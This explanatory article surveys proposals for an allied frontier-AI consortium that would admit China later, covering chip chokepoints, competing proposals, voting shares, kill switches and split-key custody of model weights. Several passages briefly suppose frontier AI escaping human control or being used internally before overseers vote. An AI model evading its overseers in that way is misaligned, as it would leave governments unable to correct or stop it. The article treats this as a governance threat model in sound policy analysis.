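# An allied consortium for frontier AI that would later admit rivals such as China

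## What does it mean to start with allies and admit rivals later?

An allied consortium for frontier AI is a proposed international body through which the United States and its allies would jointly build or govern the most advanced AI. The founders would use their combined control over the AI chip supply to restrain development elsewhere, and would later admit other states, including China. No such body exists, though Pax Silica, a US-led group, addresses the AI supply chain, which is part of what the consortium would cover.

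Several writers have developed this idea in some detail. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition of states that regulate AI to a common standard and keep chips from states that do not. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield described a similar chip agreement and a US-led development project with allies and companies as partners. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a multinational project that would invite China to join after the founders.

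### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Forethought, a research organisation, uses a demanding one, under which AGI can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do, and more cheaply. The project Forethought proposes would build AGI and then superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

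Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Developers measure training compute in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so proposals for a consortium discuss theft at length.

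Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the US began controlling exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, and tightened the controls in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped chip exports to most countries, but the Trump administration withdrew the caps.

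### The chip supply chain

Chips are the easiest ingredient of frontier AI for a government to withhold. Ideas spread through papers and conversations. CNAS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed roughly as well as OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 appeared. Advanced chips, by contrast, are physical objects made in a few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. Belfield compares the industry with the nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

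One example is Nvidia's B200, a processor for training and running large models. Nvidia designs it in the United States, using specialised software that comes mostly from American firms. Washington can bar the sale of that software to designers in a rival country, and the sale of the finished chip to buyers there.

Nvidia sends the chip's design to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the finest layers, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print with light of a very short wavelength and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence for the machine, and the Taiwanese government can stop TSMC from serving a customer. Japan also has leverage through less well-known products. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, two Japanese firms, Kokusai and Tokyo Electron,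 hold 84% of the market for one class of tools that lay thin films on wafers, and Japan supplies 53% of advanced photomasks, the master patterns for the printing. American firms hold 90% of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which several stages of fabrication require.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it. The only suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The research group Epoch AI estimates that processors leave fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and are packaged about 8 weeks before it ships. Buyers then install the chips, often by the thousand, in data centres. Many AI developers rent that capacity from American cloud companies, which can turn customers away by choice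 or on Washington's orders.

Memory and packaging deserve more attention than they usually get. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor fabrication. A government that wanted to restrict AI chips without affecting phones and laptops would therefore do best to target memory and packaging. The US has already tried this with memory. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls effectively closed that market to it.

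The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage market share. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Market | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
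| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu gives no index for fabrication itself, but Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced production at about 90%. The case for building a consortium around chips is that a fairly large number of firms compete for AI users, but very few supply the hardware.

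But the allies' hold is limited because China has its own chokepoints further up the supply chain. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which is used in some semiconductors, and processes 90% of the world's rare earths. In 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu argues that this dominance comes from refineries China chose to build, not from geology, so other states could reduce it with their own investment.

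China is also trying to replace the steps it lacks. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that scientists in a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine. It had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), which puts Chinese output of lithography machines at five a year against ASML's 130. Those five use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology, and China had only just begun to produce its own machines of the more advanced "immersion" type (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source and promised a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo,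 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile.

Enforcement is the other weak point. Belfield, writing in 2024, judged smuggling small and insignificant; CNAS wrote a year later that it had eroded the US lead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why officials find it hard to assess smuggling. Controls work only if someone can check where a chip goes after its sale and who uses it through the cloud, and the rules provide no way to do either. The allies can therefore decide who receives new chips far more reliably than they can track chips already sold. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments should deliberately keep the supply chain narrow and let chipmaking equipment go only to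 places likely to accept verification later.

### Three stages

The plan starts with a small group of founders. Forethought lists the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The Five Eyes already share secrets, the other four supply essential inputs to chipmaking, and a small group can reach agreement faster than a large one. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. This is a considerable sacrifice because TSMC has its factories in Taiwan, and Belfield includes Taiwan as a partner.

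This stage can work only if the allies agree on whom to deny and how strictly, and at present they do not always agree. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their own equipment. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government opposed the reach of the bill. He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it, as Ma (2026) reported in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in playing up the quarrel, but takes these facts from Reuters and Bloomberg. The dispute concerns the sale and servicing of older machines, and a consortium would ask much more of its members.

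Once the core exists, it sets a limit on frontier development outside. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would need the body's approval and oversight to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. That threshold is about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. A state that stayed out but kept to the same limit, and refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members, would be "in good standing". It could buy access to some of the project's models and would receive a share of the profits, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. States that refused the limit would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

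The second assumption is that the lead holds, where "lead" means the time an excluded power would need to match the consortium's best system. A state that can soon build frontier AI with its own chips has little reason to accept someone else's limit. Belfield acknowledges that this assumes progress will keep requiring more compute. If better algorithms could reduce the need for chips, or if developers could spread training across many sites, the case for all chip-based schemes would weaken. CNAS, citing a 2024 estimate, says that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take an eighth of that in two years, and a fixed limit would allow steadily more capable systems, though Forethought's draft lets the body change the limit.

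The last step is to admit other countries. Forethought would invite all of them, explicitly including China, to buy equity in the project, with votes in proportion to their shares. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the rules, but does not settle whether that should include non-democracies. This step assumes that outsiders would rather join, or at least stay in good standing, than build a rival system, steal the weights or attack the project. But O'Keefe points out that a coalition without China would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry. The founders would then need China more than they do now and have less to offer it, so a Chinese government that expected to build such an industry would have a reason to wait.

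### Joint project or coordinating coalition

People who discuss an allied consortium often confuse two bodies that would do different jobs. One is a joint project, in which member governments pay for data centres, commission the training runs and control the resulting models. Companies may still do the engineering. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would contract the work to one or more firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but would own the models. Belfield's preferred comparison is the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme in which Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors developed the F-35 for the United States and a group of paying allies, whose access depended on their contribution.

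In a coordinating coalition, companies keep building and owning their models. Governments agree on safety rules for those companies and on who may buy chips, cloud capacity and model weights. O'Keefe likens the early form of this coalition to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, and thinks it would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development. Under Belfield's equivalent, a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

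A group of states could form both a coordinating coalition and a joint project, and Belfield suggests that joining the coalition's chip agreement might be a condition of joining the project. Admitting China to the coalition would require the founders to sell it chips and verify how it used them, while admitting it to the project would bring it closer to the models themselves. Belfield would admit China to the chip agreement, giving it a way out of the present controls in return for verifiable assurances, but doubts that it should join the project because the risk of espionage would be unacceptable. Belfield would instead offer adversaries information about the project and perhaps inspections. Forethought would invite China into a joint project, but only founding members would hold parts of the encrypted weights.

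### The alternatives

There are four alternatives to an allied consortium. The US government could build AGI alone, which would avoid the delays of joint decision-making and leave one country in control of it. Governments could leave development to private companies and regulate them, which Forethought expects would allow more innovation but also more racing. The United States and China could agree between themselves on mutual limits or a shared project, and bring in other states later. Or a UN-led body could include every state from the start, which would give it a stronger claim to legitimacy but a greater risk of deadlock in the Security Council.

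## Who has proposed it, and where do they disagree?

Six proposals published between October 2023 and June 2026 show how the idea of an allied consortium developed. Most would use control over chips to restrain outsiders. They differ on whether the members should build AI themselves, whether anyone else may build it, and what China would have to do to join.

### A single developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one institution a monopoly on advanced AI. Its member states would forbid everyone else to train models with more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations. That is a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, by Belfield's figures, and a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty.

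Member governments would order cloud companies in their territory to refuse training runs above the compute limit, and would check one another's enforcement. According to the proposal, this would need no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. As chips became cheaper and more common, members would also have to keep a directory of them, and deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that had not signed or did not comply. If better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute, the consortium would lower the limit.

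The consortium would work slowly on purpose. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and only then build stronger ones. If it could not show that a model was safe, it would stop and wait for new research. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and have no connection to the internet. The proposal acknowledges that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a monopoly.

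Hausenloy and colleagues do not require members to be democracies. They suggest that the United States and China could champion the project together with an initial coalition, provided the founders promised early and credibly that all other countries could take part. They also describe a narrower start, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development ban large training runs at home and later turn those bans into a treaty. They do not address political feasibility or choose between the two. To guard against espionage, they would open the ban to many states but let only a few take part in the research. States without access to the laboratory would still receive its scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share.

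*Taking control* (2023), a paper from the same month, combined the consortium with a worldwide cap on compute, arguing that the consortium could study dangerous systems without racing if nobody else could train comparable models. This works only if the cap covers every country able to train such models, so a version that started without China would not get the benefit until China signed.

### The coalitions of 2024

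The proposals of 2024 gave much more weight to rivalry with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June. In one essay, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through a joint venture with AI and cloud companies. He wanted other countries to take part on two quite different sets of terms.

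Aschenbrenner proposed that a close alliance of democracies build superintelligence. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members their industry. He modeled this alliance on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A much larger group of countries, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on uses with military potential. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that renounced military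 uses.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal last, once it was clear that the United States would win. The alliance would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules. He expected Beijing to agree because it would have no better option, and he hoped the offer would forestall a last-ditch attack on the project.

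Aschenbrenner called an earlier safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would not have given either the upper hand. A lead of a few months in superintelligence might, so both sides would have a strong reason to cheat. He preferred that the democracies get about two years ahead and spend part of that time on safety. But he thought China could catch up by making adequate chips with older processes, building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. If he was right about that, the democracies might never get the lead that his offer depended on.

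O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, published in July, also took Eisenhower's plan as a model but left the building of AI to companies. O'Keefe asked member states for three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Members would hold frontier AI in their territory to common standards aimed at catastrophic risks. If tests found no dangerous capabilities in a model, each state could treat it as it liked.
- **Benefit sharing.** The states that gained most from AI would help the others, especially poorer members, with cheap access to models, computing capacity to run them, or cash.
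- **Nonproliferation.** Members would keep high-risk systems from non-members through security rules for model weights and through export controls, which O'Keefe would extend from chips to cloud capacity and weights.

The commitments support one another because shared benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulating, and export controls would stop non-members from undercutting those states. A central organisation would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Inspectors, other members and the intelligence services of the most powerful members would look for violations. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to frontier hardware and software.

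O'Keefe identified two serious problems with this. A state could join, collect chips and model weights as its share of the benefits, and then leave. Governments might also exempt their own AI projects from the rules they imposed on companies. The second problem would be acute if, as Aschenbrenner predicted, the leading project belonged to the US government.

In October, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from the title of a forthcoming paper by the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the adversaries would become isolated and would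 eventually do better to take the same offer and stop competing. Amodei thought that even a temporary advantage might be enough to start this process.

Amodei's offer to autocracies was less generous than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would have guaranteed noninterference, whereas Amodei hoped that democracies would use their superior AI to get uncensored information into autocracies and that dissidents there would benefit. The Chinese Communist Party could perhaps accept Aschenbrenner's offer if it had lost the race, but by accepting Amodei's it would be helping to build a world in which it was less likely to survive.

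Both men drew replies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Brakel (2024) responded to Aschenbrenner in *Panda vs. Eagle*, arguing that cooperation with China would serve American interests much better than an adversarial strategy. Tegmark called the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security in *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

The last proposal of the year, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), was more cautious. It took no position on how soon AGI would arrive or whether governments should push to build it. It recommended that governments first find out what enemies could do with the most advanced AI, and prepare defences. This might require training models specifically to be capable of harm. Private companies would do most of the work.

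Zelikow and colleagues proposed three circles of cooperation. The smallest would grow out of the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. They warned against automatically extending it to the rest of the Five Eyes, whom Forethought later listed as founders. A larger circle, the "Compute Suppliers' Group", would bring together the states that control the hardware supply chain. The widest would consist of scientific exchange, such as the international report on AI safety chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which China already took part.

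China would be welcome in the suppliers' group if it created its own AI safety institute, which is the easiest condition in any of the six proposals. The proposal notes that countries which cooperate on nuclear defence also sit in the wider Nuclear Suppliers Group, so China's presence need not compromise the small circle. But the value of membership is unclear, because the group's members now withhold chips from China. They would have to relax those controls or refuse to supply a fellow member.

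### Amodei's coalition of 2026

Amodei set out a much more detailed plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He argued that the risks were no longer speculative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could threaten the financial system and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He wanted the US government to regulate such models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine large models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block any model that failed. The coalition would extend these rules, and others on employment and civil liberties, to all its members.

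The coalition's main source of leverage would be the chip supply chain. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. Amodei credited export controls with a large part of the American lead over China and wanted them tightened. He was less clear about countries that are neither members nor adversaries, proposing at one point to deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition and at another only to adversaries. The difference would matter to a country such as Brazil or India in deciding whether to join.

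As a first step, Amodei endorsed two bills in Congress, OVERWATCH and the MATCH Act, which the Dutch government has since opposed. He expected aligned democracies to join readily, but the Dutch reaction suggests that even they may resist when the United States sets the terms.

Members would also defend each other with AI. They would jointly ensure sufficient production of drones and cyberdefences and share intelligence gathered with AI. This obligation, which *Chips for Peace* does not include, would make the coalition a military alliance as well as a trading bloc. The economic benefits would include common medical rules that speed up approval of AI-designed drugs, and help for developing countries in using AI.

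The coalition would have no laboratory of its own. Its members would coordinate as sovereign states, and companies would continue to build the models under national regulation. This fits Amodei's view that neither governments nor companies can safely control such powerful systems alone. It also suits Anthropic, which would keep its models and gain from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

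Membership would begin with ideologically aligned democracies. The coalition would then gradually admit countries that were "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards" in exchange for the benefits. It would make membership as attractive as possible and keep increasing the disadvantages of staying out. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. If some regimes remained committed to repression, Amodei thought, the coalition would still leave democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete them.

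Those standards go well beyond safety testing. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants for the United States, where he would ban fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement and stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. A one-party state could in principle meet these conditions without holding elections. But China would have to dismantle much of the surveillance it now uses to control dissent, which is hard to reconcile with full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not say who would judge whether an applicant qualified, and he mentions China only as a target of export controls. Even so, the terms are milder than in 2024, when he expected adversaries to give up competing with democracies.

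### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Does the body build AI? | Is it a monopoly? | Must members be democracies? | When and how could China enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | Yes | Yes, above 10²⁴ operations | No | As a founder, or later by signing the treaty |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Yes, in a US-led project | That is the aim | Only in the alliance that builds | Once the US is clearly winning, as a recipient of benefits |
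| O'Keefe, July 2024 | No | No | Undecided | By accepting the three commitments, if the founders admit non-democracies |
| Amodei, October 2024 | No, companies do | No, but it seeks a clear lead | The core must be; others must support promoting democracy | When isolation makes giving up the contest its best option |
| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | Only to study threats and defences | No | Not in the wider circles | The suppliers' group, after creating a safety institute |
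| Amodei, June 2026 | No, companies do | No | Only at the start | By meeting the standards, including limits on repression |

The proposals are closely connected, so their points of agreement count for less than if they had been developed independently. Zelikow and colleagues cite O'Keefe. Jason Matheny, one of Zelikow's co-authors, heads RAND, the source of the term "entente", and Amodei thanks both Matheny and Cuéllar for comments on his 2026 essay.

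The disagreement over China comes largely from what each author fears most. Hausenloy and colleagues mainly fear that developers will lose control of a powerful system, which would be as dangerous in California as in Beijing. In their view, every developer therefore has to stop, so having China as a member is valuable from the start. Aschenbrenner and Amodei share that fear, but they also fear what an authoritarian government would do with a system it could control. They therefore think that admitting China too early could create the danger the coalition is meant to prevent.

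Both camps want enough time to make AI safe. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a limit that binds everyone, while Aschenbrenner proposes a head start over China. The limit would fail if a major power ignored it. China could end the head start by stealing the model weights or catching up. Rejecting either plan requires a judgement about how well governments can verify a limit and how long the allies can stay ahead.

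### What "admit rivals later" means

These authors have at least three different things in mind when they talk about letting rivals in later.

The first is admission after reform. In Amodei's 2024 version, countries earn the benefits by supporting the promotion of democracy, and in his 2026 version they must give up AI-powered repression. China would have to change how it governs its own people. This condition is the most demanding and the hardest to measure, and existing members could easily say that an applicant has not changed enough.

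Others would admit a rival that accepts safety rules, without requiring it to change its political system. Zelikow and colleagues ask China only for a safety institute, while O'Keefe's basic offer requires it to regulate its developers and help stop proliferation. Aschenbrenner makes the much larger demand that China abandon superintelligence, and even then he would not admit it to the alliance that builds it. Forethought's plan to sell China a share in the project also belongs in this group. Inspectors can check a limit on training runs more easily than a government's respect for civil liberties, so such a rule gives an applicant a clearer idea of what it must do.

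In closing remarks on China, O'Keefe describes a third possibility, in which the founders admit a rival because excluding it no longer works. This would happen if China built its own chip industry and made enough good chips, even if it had not reformed or passed a test. O'Keefe notes that ideological opponents who shared an interest in avoiding catastrophe also reached agreements during the Cold War.

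O'Keefe and Aschenbrenner expect the bargain with China to come at different times. Aschenbrenner would negotiate once China had clearly lost and the allies could largely dictate the terms. In O'Keefe's scenario, China could ask for much more, perhaps including an equal say in the rules.

The difference already matters for China's choices. If the founders insist on political reform, building a domestic chip industry brings China no closer to membership, though it makes membership less necessary. If they will admit China only after export controls have failed, China's surest way to join is to make the controls fail as fast as it can. Founders who want China to slow down would have to offer it membership on the condition that it meets safety terms, while the controls still work.

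## How would a jointly governed project work?

*My favourite version of an international AGI project*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2026), gives an unusually concrete design for a joint project. Forethought, where MacAskill is a senior research fellow, published the same text, including its draft treaty, in January 2026. He tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, but expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The details still matter because they determine how much power the allies would have, and the note and its draft treaty differ on this.

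### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill modelled the project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964, and its network covered every continent by 1969. Members invested capital, paid to use the network and shared the returns. An American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat and hired other firms to build the satellites.

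According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US had the technology and money to build a global satellite network alone. It shared control largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, though it also needed other countries to agree to ground stations and radio frequencies. Votes were based on each member's use of the system. The US started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

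On fourteen important matters, however, the US needed another 12.5% of the votes, which it could not get without some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that 8.5%, so Europe could delay a launch but could not stop one the three supported. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

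### Shares and money

Under MacAskill's design, the United States would hold 52% of the equity. The other eight founders (the rest of the Five Eyes and the four chip-supplying countries) would hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive another 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals could buy these shares, but only countries would vote.

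Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill does not say how the eight allies would divide their 15%. An equal split would give each about 1.9% and a seat. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get well under 1%.

Shares would be expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project's runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If members paid in proportion to their shares, a 1% share of a $1 trillion run would cost $10 billion. Few poor countries could buy much of the 23% at that price.

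Existing institutions show the same pattern. Druschke and Nievas (2026) studied more than 60 international organisations and found that richer countries accumulate power where votes have a fixed price. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to their GDP, and high-income countries hold 70% of the votes. According to the World Inequality Database (2026), institutions with concentrated voting also direct a disproportionate share of resources to geopolitically aligned countries. MacAskill's reserved 10% would offset this a little by giving India, for instance, roughly 1% of the project for free.

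### Who could outvote whom

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them even if every other shareholder objected. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so the US could also block any of them alone. Blocking takes more than a third of the votes. The eight allies have 15% between them, so they would need over 18 more percentage points from outside shareholders.

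To pass a major decision, the US would need 14.7 points from others. The founding allies' 15 points would be just enough. But the outside shareholders would hold 33 points, so if enough of them sided with the US, it would not need any founding ally's support.

These figures are based on countries buying the whole 23%. If companies bought it instead, the result would depend on how the project counted non-voting shares.

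| Counting assumption | US share | Other eight founders | Could the US pass a major decision alone? | Could the eight block one together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23%, and all shares vote | 52% | 15% | No | No |
| Companies buy all 23%, and only the other 77% counts | 67.5% | 19.5% | Yes | No |
| As above, but the reserved 10% has no votes either | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes | No |
| Companies buy all 23%, which still counts in the total | 52% | 15% | No | Yes |

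A country's vote share most naturally means its share of the votes that members can cast. On the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23%, the US would then have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. It would lose its two-thirds majority once other countries had bought a little more than one percentage point.

Washington's position may be even stronger than that, because the reserved shares may carry no votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive and non-members in good standing do not. But if the company shares counted in the total, the allies would gain a veto, because without them only 62 of the 100 points could support a proposal. The treaty would need to state the counting rule, since that rule determines whether Washington has to consult anyone.

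MacAskill's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, which would protect the allies under any counting rule. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the US would need five allies, and any four allies could block a decision, however small their shares. But the draft treaty omits this condition. If governments signed it as written, and companies held the 23%, the US might be able to choose the developer, release the model weights and even amend the treaty without any ally's consent.

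The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries already uses a similar double test. It can amend its rules only with the support of three-fifths of its members holding four-fifths of the votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Civil society groups have asked for major decisions at the IMF and World Bank to require a majority of member states as well as of shareholders, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2020). MacAskill's condition is narrower because it counts only founders, so countries that joined later would have no equivalent protection.

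The voting survey also shows the drawbacks of favouring the US as strongly as MacAskill does. Weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful states to join, but weaker members risk exploitation, and compliance tends to be lower. ITER, the project to develop fusion power, also weights votes, but its largest member, the European Union, has 45% of them and each other member has 10%. Many ITER decisions, including the budget, require unanimity. Requiring unanimity would protect the allies much better than MacAskill's rule, but it would let any one member hold up the work.

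The nine founders would together hold 67% of the votes, enough to pass major decisions. If they agreed among themselves, the rest of the world could not outvote them even by buying every share on sale. A reader of Forethought's note on the forum LessWrong called the plan a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes. The reader wrongly attributed the full 67% to the Five Eyes alone, but the complaint is otherwise sound.

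### What the votes would cover

The draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote for these decisions:

- choosing the company that develops the AI
- constraining the written principles that govern the AI's behaviour
- deploying a model, releasing its weights or passing the intellectual property to a company
- excluding an applicant, or deciding whether a non-member is in good standing
- amending or enforcing the treaty

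The members would also need a two-thirds vote to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safety measures. All other decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own.

A two-thirds rule makes it easier to block decisions than to make them. That works well for the release of model weights, which the allies may mainly want to prevent, but badly for enforcement. If the US broke the treaty, the other members would need a two-thirds vote to respond. The US could block that vote alone, because it would hold at least 52% of the votes and the draft does not stop a member from voting on its own case.

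The treaty's list of major decisions also has gaps. It omits the decision to start a larger training run, although the scaling policy might restrict this. The project could also change the limit on training runs outside it, and the list omits this too, so the US could apparently change the limit alone. The treaty does not define deployment either. If the word covers only release to outside users, the managers could use a new model for AI research inside the project before the allies had voted on it, and that use could turn AGI into superintelligence.

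### Contractors and information

A member that wanted to train its own large model would need the project's approval, and overseers would verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Companies could keep developing many commercial products, but only the project and its contractors would build systems capable of accelerating AI research.

The US government would control daily operations. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as a strength of the plan, because giving the allies influence over only a few decisions makes the project more acceptable to the US and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. But the allies can use that influence only if they know what the developers have built, and MacAskill does not describe how they would find out.

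*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests safeguards for a project run by the US government alone. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a specified list. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Before starting each new stage, developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems.

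This board would fill the largest gap in MacAskill's list of major decisions. In a joint project, it would help the allies only if it included experts from their countries and those experts received reports as quickly as Washington did. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An allied version would have to deliver warnings to nine capitals that quickly.

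### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's main fear about the United States as a partner is that it might build AGI with its allies and then take full control of the data centres. The United States would host half the computing capacity, partly because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand, and other founders would host the rest. The note adds two technical safeguards, but neither is in the draft treaty.

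The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres, but MacAskill does not say whether one leader could act alone. If one could, a single mistaken or compromised government could halt a project worth trillions of dollars. If a shutdown required six founders, the US could keep the data centres running by persuading three allies not to act.

MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept kill switches. In a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own a fraction of the processors and be able to destroy its own.

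For the other safeguard, the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill suggests a cryptographic method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In practice, engineers would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and then split the key. To do so, they would treat the key as a number *s*, pick five random numbers *a*₁ to *a*₅, and form the polynomial

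*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime number. The first founder would receive the value *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six values determine the whole polynomial and therefore reveal the key, which is *f*(0). Five values fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who pooled their parts would learn nothing. The principle is the same as in drawing a straight line, which takes two points, because one point alone could lie on any number of lines.

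A spy who wanted a stored model would have to steal parts from six governments. But if four founders lost or withheld their parts, nobody could recover the model. The parts are also interchangeable, so six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States, even though they could never outvote it. Washington would probably insist on a version that always required its part.

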